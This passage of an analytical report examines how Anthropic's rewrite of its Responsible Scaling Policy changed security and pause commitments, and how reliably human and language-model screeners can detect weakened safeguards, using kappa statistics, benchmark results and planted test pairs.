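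Under version 2.2, reaching the comparable threshold would have required at least security against theft by states. It is uncertain whether the old threshold would have been met, because it used a fixed historical baseline. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plan, which includes security research and the central records. In October, Anthropic thought it might reach the threshold as soon as early 2027 and expected to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then. When it determined that it had reached the threshold, the target dates for the records and for its broad security improvements had not yet arrived.

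The new process did produce some outside scrutiny. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Readers of the public report couldn't have found this problem. METR reviewed the pace of research and did not test whether anyone could steal the weights.

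At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to work on security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to pause if it fell short of a mandatory security standard and had no adequate interim measures. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks this wise. The delay is good evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but it doesn't change any verdict in the table.

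### Was the rewrite a retreat?

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that one company can't make the world safe by pausing development while others continue. If careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

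This argument explains some rows much better than others. Pausing and defending against states could both make a company fall behind its competitors, so Anthropic's reluctance to promise them alone makes sense. Mapping threats or planning an audit takes little effort by comparison, and competitors' behavior is a poor reason to stop promising either. Anthropic's complaint about rigid lists also doesn't fit version 2.2, which already stated ASL-3 security as an outcome.

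Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of his original goals was to create "forcing functions", commitments that push a company to work urgently on reducing risk. He argued that some of the old requirements had instead come to distort safety work.

The Roadmap gives some support to Karnofsky's argument. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security practices from May 15 to September 30 so that the people involved could first work on broader security improvements, an order it said it expected to benefit safety more. A binding deadline might have forced it to do the less useful work first. But Karnofsky's argument is strongest against requirements that fix a method or a date. The requirement to be "highly protected" against theft fixes neither, so it is harder to see how it would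 have distorted Anthropic's priorities, unless Anthropic thought the threshold for applying it was wrong.

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports for increasing transparency but noted that they rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

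The security project illustrates the problem with self-reporting, because Anthropic decided for itself that the goal was complete. In October, it said that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project and was starting to use the controls. It also said that it had not focused on the physical security controls mentioned in the original goal, and it deserves credit for disclosing this. GovAI's point about honesty is a reason to approve of the rewrite, but it doesn't change any "reduced" entry in the table, because being honest about withdrawing a promise doesn't keep the promise in force.

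The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the harshest reading. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He said the company promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

The table mostly supports Mowshowitz's criticism on releases. The old policy named conditions under which Anthropic had to stop, and the new one keeps them only for cases that depend on competitors. His criticism fits the safeguards on existing models less well, because "maintain or improve" forbids some reductions that version 2.2 would have allowed. He thought the most important commitments were the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the requirement for senior approval of big advances. These commitments all concern process and don't set a level of security.

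### Which verdicts would survive a second reader?

Two careful readers would probably agree that Anthropic reduced its duty to pause, its requirement for security against state attackers, and the range of capabilities that trigger ASL-3 protection. These reductions are clear from the wording, and Anthropic itself says that it moved from unconditional commitments to plans and recommendations. The readers should also agree that approval of the safeguards became more frequent.

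Readers could easily disagree about the rest. One who treats "maintain or improve" as a firm promise with the May 2025 measures as its baseline would say that Anthropic kept its named controls, while one who follows the footnote back to the duty to "track and report" would say that it kept very little. Someone who counts an outside review of a Risk Report as a kind of audit would find no reduction in auditing, but someone who wants a person to test the servers by attacking them would find one.

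Anthropic could have settled most of these disagreements in a few pages. It could have published a table showing where each old requirement went, and said whether the company column binds Anthropic or only summarizes other documents. It could also have recorded its ASL-3 controls as of February 24, 2026, and given the sensitive details to an outside reviewer, so someone could later check whether it had maintained them. A sentence on which old duties remained in the compliance framework would have helped too. Version 3.0 needed a list explaining each change far more than version 3.4 did, for which Anthropic listed and explained five fairly small changes in the changelog.

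## How consistently people and language models judge such changes

Different readers could reach different verdicts on several parts of Anthropic's rewrite, and a screener's verdicts are of little use if the next screener would reverse them. The closest measurement of how people judge these texts is the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues. They aimed to score whole frameworks, and compared versions only because two companies revised theirs during the study.

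### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI groups its 65 criteria into four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (which includes the safeguards) and governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the total, and the criteria within an area carry different weights. A criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company gets 0 if its framework never mentions the subject, 25 for "limited information", 75 for "substantial detail" and 100 for the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", although on some criteria a company can make up for tentative wording by letting outside auditors check its practices.

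For SaferAI's ratings of twelve companies, one researcher scored governance and another scored everything else. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores (one per company per criterion). When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, the team re-scored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. SaferAI published the quotes and reasoning behind every score, more than 100,000 words in all, so anyone who disagrees with a score can see exactly where their judgment differs.

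Stelling and colleagues give no agreement statistic in their account of the method. They say that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal", which shows that four colleagues could settle their differences but not how large those differences were at the start. The reviewers also worked from scores that someone had already given, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. A statistic based on the reviewers' changes would therefore probably overstate how well independent readers agree.

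SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third of the twelve. SaferAI disclosed this, and G42 may well deserve its rank, but a second rating by a team with no connection to any of the companies would be a useful check.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about ambiguous passages, or about whether a company has "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion. A bigger limitation for screening is that they check whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A revision that raised the threshold would reduce the required safeguards but might not lower the company's score.

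Overall scores are also too coarse to detect most single edits. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a company that fell from 50 percent to 10 percent on one of them would lose only about 0.6 points overall (40 ÷ 65), and it could regain them by setting up a risk committee. The study's text and tables give different governance scores for G42 (42 and 38 percent), which changes its overall score by a full point. This discrepancy hardly matters for ranking twelve companies, but it is larger than the change a screener would be looking for.

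### Marks for detail

Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that Amazon's framework describes the company's security over nearly three pages and names particular encryption standards. Anthropic got 40 percent because version 2.2 of its policy listed detailed measures for ASL-2 but described ASL-3 mostly by the result that security should achieve.

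This is reasonable for SaferAI's purpose, since an outsider can hold Amazon to a named encryption standard. But that doesn't mean Amazon's framework requires stronger protection than Anthropic's did. Encryption does little against an employee who has permission to decrypt the weights, even if the framework describes the encryption exactly.

A scorer using a rubric like this can therefore mark down a revision that requires just as much as before. In the earlier example of two-person approval, changing "read, copy or move" to "all access" removed detail without reducing the requirement, but the revision could easily lose marks. A scorer could also have raised the mark for Anthropic's 2025 insider footnote because it gained a definition and became more specific, even though the standard now covered fewer attackers.

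SaferAI partly avoids this problem because it scores the required level of protection separately from the measures. On the criterion for describing that level in words, G42 got 90 percent and Google DeepMind got 75 percent. A developer that replaced a list of measures with a demanding required outcome might lose marks on one criterion and gain them on another, so a screener would learn more from the changes in those two scores than from the total.

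### Grades from A to F

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a simpler scheme with seven criteria, 21 indicators and grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Their criteria, such as robustness, are much broader than SaferAI's, which cover particular practices. They suggested applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts answer separately, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. They did not grade any frameworks.

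Broad grades leave more room for disagreement about what a criterion means, but a company is less likely to score well just by writing more. Neither rubric measures what a new version permits that the old one ruled out, so two versions could both get a B for robustness even if the developer dropped its only outside test in the newer one.

Alaga and colleagues also suggest that graders might combine three broad qualities, effectiveness, adherence and assurance, by multiplying them. This punishes a low score more than an average does. If a framework scores 0.8 on all three, the product is 0.51. If a revision raises effectiveness to 1.0 and lowers assurance to 0.6, the average stays at 0.8 but the product falls to 0.48. A larger gain elsewhere would still hide the loss, though: if adherence also rose to 0.9, the product would be 0.54, higher than before. (Their formula gives each quality a weight,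 but in a product the weights only multiply every framework's result by the same number, so they can't change a ranking.)

### Agreement beyond chance

To measure consistency directly, two screeners can judge the same pairs of clauses without talking to each other. Suppose they judge 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Screener B: "reduced" | Screener B: "not reduced" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screener A: "reduced"** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
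| **Screener A: "not reduced"** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 pairs. Raters who answered at random in the same proportions would also agree often, because most pairs are "not reduced". Each rater says "reduced" 25 percent of the time, so by chance both would say "reduced" on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 percent of pairs and "not reduced" on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 62.5 percent.

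Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the screeners achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47.

Kappa runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, so the screeners' score of 0.47 is a little under halfway. The table shows that they agreed on only 15 of the 35 pairs that at least one of them flagged.

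Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, matters most when reductions are rare. If two screeners both say "reduced" on 2 pairs and "not reduced" on 88, and disagree on another 10, with each saying "reduced" on 5 of them, they agree 90 percent of the time but kappa is only 0.23. Reporting only percent agreement can therefore make a worse result look better.

Even 100 pairs give only a rough estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.47 is about 0.26 to 0.68. A high kappa also doesn't show that the screeners are right, because two people who both skip footnotes will miss the same reductions and still agree.

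### Language models as readers

A language model can compare two long frameworks in minutes, so it is an obvious candidate for screening. It would have to judge entailment, or whether one statement must be true if another is. "We will log every access to the weights" entails "we will log contractors' access to the weights", but the reverse doesn't hold. A new clause that entails the old one is at least as strict. Vatsa and colleagues answered this kind of question with a solver, which gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model works from the wording and its answers can vary.

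*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models by repeatedly asking each the same 500 legal questions in identical wording. The models gave inconsistent answers to 10.6, 43.0 and 50.4 percent of the questions. Those models are now almost two years old, and current ones may be much more consistent, but a screener can easily check by asking each question several times.

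The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, though this is about twice the 11.5 expected if their instabilities were independent. Using several models from different developers should therefore help, since one will often be stable where another isn't. The researchers reported no unsound legal analysis behind the conflicting answers they examined. When a model keeps giving different answers about a clause, the clause itself may support both readings, so the screener should consider "undetermined" before attributing the inconsistency to model error.

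Rewording the question can change a model's answer too. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested newer models on the ordinary meaning of legal terms and again found them unstable. It builds on an earlier experiment by Choi, which used a language model to paraphrase the scenario, the question and the term, and also gave reason for caution. The 2025 paper adds that even a consistent model's conclusion about a word's ordinary meaning may not accurately reflect what people understand by it.

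The dispute over Anthropic's footnote depended on whether most readers take "insider" to include a cloud company's staff. Habryka's informal survey suggested that they don't. Even if a model answered "yes" a hundred times out of a hundred, that would show only that its answer was stable. For ordinary words, a screener should treat a model's answer as one possible reading and ask some people as well.

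### What the TASTE benchmark adds

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could match experienced researchers' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals. This task closely resembles comparing two versions of a framework, since both involve reading two texts and making a judgement that is hard to verify.

Ten researchers scored model-written proposals. Four of them read each group of three proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues report that before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher called strongly confident. The final benchmark, which also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, has 92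 pairs of proposals and an estimated human agreement of 77 percent.

With two options and no ties, guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, so 77 percent agreement is equivalent to a kappa of 0.54. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.20. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

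The test conditions may also explain part of the gap between models and people. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Others asked what would happen if the models could debate each other, as the researchers had.

Two of the models' biases matter for screening. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, the probability that a model gave to its choice moved by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric in their instructions warned against this. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs whose proposals responded to the same question. A model that sees a developer's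 changelog beside two versions of a clause could make the same mistake, and judge how well the edit fits its stated reason instead of what the edit permits.

The accuracy figures probably don't transfer to safeguard changes. They measure agreement with the researchers' preferences, because nobody can prove which of two research proposals is better. A reduction in a safeguard can often be proved with an example of an arrangement that the new text permits and the old text didn't, which anyone can check against both texts.

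Models can do much better at research tasks when a measurable result determines the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight fixed research problems while a separate agent did the coding, and scored them by how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Judging whether a clause permits something new probably falls between the two tests, because comparing "every year" with "every two years" has a definite answer but comparing "highly protected" with "maintain or improve" takes interpretation.

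In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent partly by leaving out pairs on which researchers were unsure or gave the proposals similar scores. A screener has to give an answer for every clause, including the ones that *TASTE* would have filtered out.

### Checks a screener can run

Some simple checks can show whether a screener, human or model, is judging the text or reacting to something else.

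Someone who thinks companies always weaken their promises will look harder for losses in the newer text, and someone who trusts the company may do the reverse. Labeling the versions A and B and removing dates, version numbers, the company's name and the changelog can hide which version is newer, but not always, because a model may have seen a well-known framework in training and a specialist may recognize it. This should work better for single clauses than for whole documents.

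One way to test a model's consistency is to show it version A before version B, then B before A. Suppose it gives a 70 percent chance that B requires less when A comes first, and 45 percent when B comes first. Baig and colleagues averaged a model's answers over both orders, which here would give 57.5 percent, so the model would narrowly find a reduction. But the two orders give opposite verdicts, and the choice of order is arbitrary, so a person should look at the pair. Rewording the question a few times is a similar test.

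Reversing a change tests whether a screener judges consistently. A consistent screener can't call it harmless to delete "periodically" but a strengthening to insert it. The easiest way to run this check is to ask two questions at separate times: whether the new version permits something the old one forbade, and whether the old version permits something the new one forbade.

If the answer to both questions is yes, the versions are incomparable, and changing either one into the other is a reduction because something is lost. For example, if a developer replaces an outside test with insider monitoring, a screener should flag the change, and should also flag the reverse. A screener who flags only the loss of the outside test has probably decided which safeguard is better, which is the reviewer's job.

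**Plant pairs with known answers.** Mix some invented revisions in with the real ones, without telling the screener which is which. They should include traps in both directions:

| Old clause | New clause | Correct answer | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will test our filters every month." | "We will rigorously and comprehensively test our filters every quarter." | Reduced: only four tests a year would comply | Rewarding a tougher tone |
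| "Staff must not copy model weights to laptops, phones or USB drives." | "Staff must not copy model weights to any device." | Not reduced | Penalizing lost detail |
| "We will log every access to model weights." | "We will log every access to model weights, except during maintenance." | Reduced | Treating added words as added duties |
| "We will keep access logs for 30 days." | "We will keep access logs for as long as necessary." | Undetermined | Guessing |

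A perfect score on a few planted pairs is weak evidence. If a screener catches all 20 planted reductions, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes about 60 planted reductions without a miss. Invented edits also tend to be simpler than real ones, which can spread a single change over three sections and a footnote. The pairs need to stay private too, or later models may learn the answers in training. Sherburn keeps the *TasteVal* tasks unreleased for the same reason.

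All of these checks work better if the screener has to give a reason that someone else can verify. To support an answer of "reduced", the screener must describe one arrangement that complies with the new wording but not the old. A model that invents a reduction will usually fail to give a valid example, and a reviewer can find this out within minutes. A wrong "not reduced" is harder to catch because it comes with no example to check.

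### What the errors cost

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs contain a real reduction. A screener detects 80 percent of the reductions and wrongly flags 15 percent of the other pairs. It therefore sends 28 pairs to review, 16 with real reductions and 12 with harmless changes. The other four reductions are among the 72 pairs that it clears.

The screener is right on 84 of the 100 pairs. A screener that cleared every pair would be right on 80, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a screener.

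If only 5 of the 100 pairs contained a reduction, the same screener would flag about 18 pairs, of which only about 4 would contain one. Reviewers who find that most flags are false may start skimming them, so a screener that works well on a major rewrite could do badly on a series of small updates.

Using three screeners changes the balance between missed reductions and false alarms. The table assumes that each screener has the same error rates as before, that they make mistakes independently, and, purely for illustration, that a missed reduction is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

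| Rule for flagging a pair | Reductions caught, of 20 | False alarms | Pairs sent to review | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener flags it | 16 | 12 | 28 | 92 |
| At least two of three flag it | 17.9 | 4.9 | 22.8 | 46 |
| Any of three flags it | 19.8 | 30.9 | 50.7 | 34 |

A majority vote does better than a single screener on every measure. Letting any one screener flag a pair gives the lowest overall loss, but it sends half the pairs to review. If reviewers had time for only 25 pairs, the majority vote would be the better choice.

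In practice, screeners' errors aren't independent. Three copies of one model will probably miss the same footnote, so adding copies would help less than if their errors were independent. The legal experiment is mildly encouraging for panels of different models, but it measured whether the models gave inconsistent answers on the same questions, not whether they made the same mistakes.

### What to do with "undetermined"

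Sometimes the text doesn't settle whether the new version requires less. Screeners need to agree in advance how to record these cases. If two screeners interpret all 100 pairs the same way and find 20 of them undetermined, but one records those 20 as "reduced" and the other as "not reduced", their measured agreement will be 80 percent even though they agree on what the clauses mean.

The strongest reason to count "undetermined" as a reduction is that the developer controls the wording. If vague clauses passed, a developer could drop a safeguard unflagged by replacing it with a vague phrase instead of deleting it. The developer also knows what it meant and could clarify the clause in a sentence, while outsiders can only guess. The NRC followed this reasoning when it assumed that a security plan had become less effective because the operator no longer said which posts were armed.

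Comparing the harm from the two errors also supports sending undetermined changes to review. A screener should send a pair to review if the chance of a reduction, p, times the harm from missing one is greater than the chance that the change is harmless, 1 − p, times the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the screener should send every pair for which p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Few screeners who call a change undetermined would put the chance of a reduction that low.

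But that only justifies reviewing the change, not calling it a reduction. Under "We will keep access logs for as long as necessary," a developer might keep its logs for a year instead of 30 days. A screener who reported a reduction would be making a claim that the text doesn't support. Journalists and regulators may also repeat the label. A company that gets the same verdict for an honest outcome-based clause as for a deletion has less reason to write the honest clause, and might keep an obsolete list of controls to avoid the accusation.

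Counting every vague clause as a reduction would also confuse old vagueness with new. If both versions require "appropriate" monitoring, the amount is unclear in both, but the revision hasn't made anything worse. There is much more reason to suspect a reduction when the old clause specified something that the new one leaves open, as with the 30-day logs.

The best default is to select "undetermined" revisions for review just like "reduced" ones, but to report the two verdicts separately. The screener should record what the old text specified that the new text doesn't, so the reviewer knows what to ask the developer. If the developer doesn't reply, the verdict should stay "undetermined" and the revision uncleared. Recording silence as "reduced" would put pressure on the developer but make the record less accurate.

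The comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has eight rows marked "reduced", two "undetermined" and one "not reduced". The undetermined rows leave open which security controls Anthropic must keep and how it protects weights on its partners' systems. Anthropic could answer both questions. A reader would not learn about them from a single figure, whether it counted the undetermined rows as reductions (ten out of eleven) or ignored them (eight out of nine).
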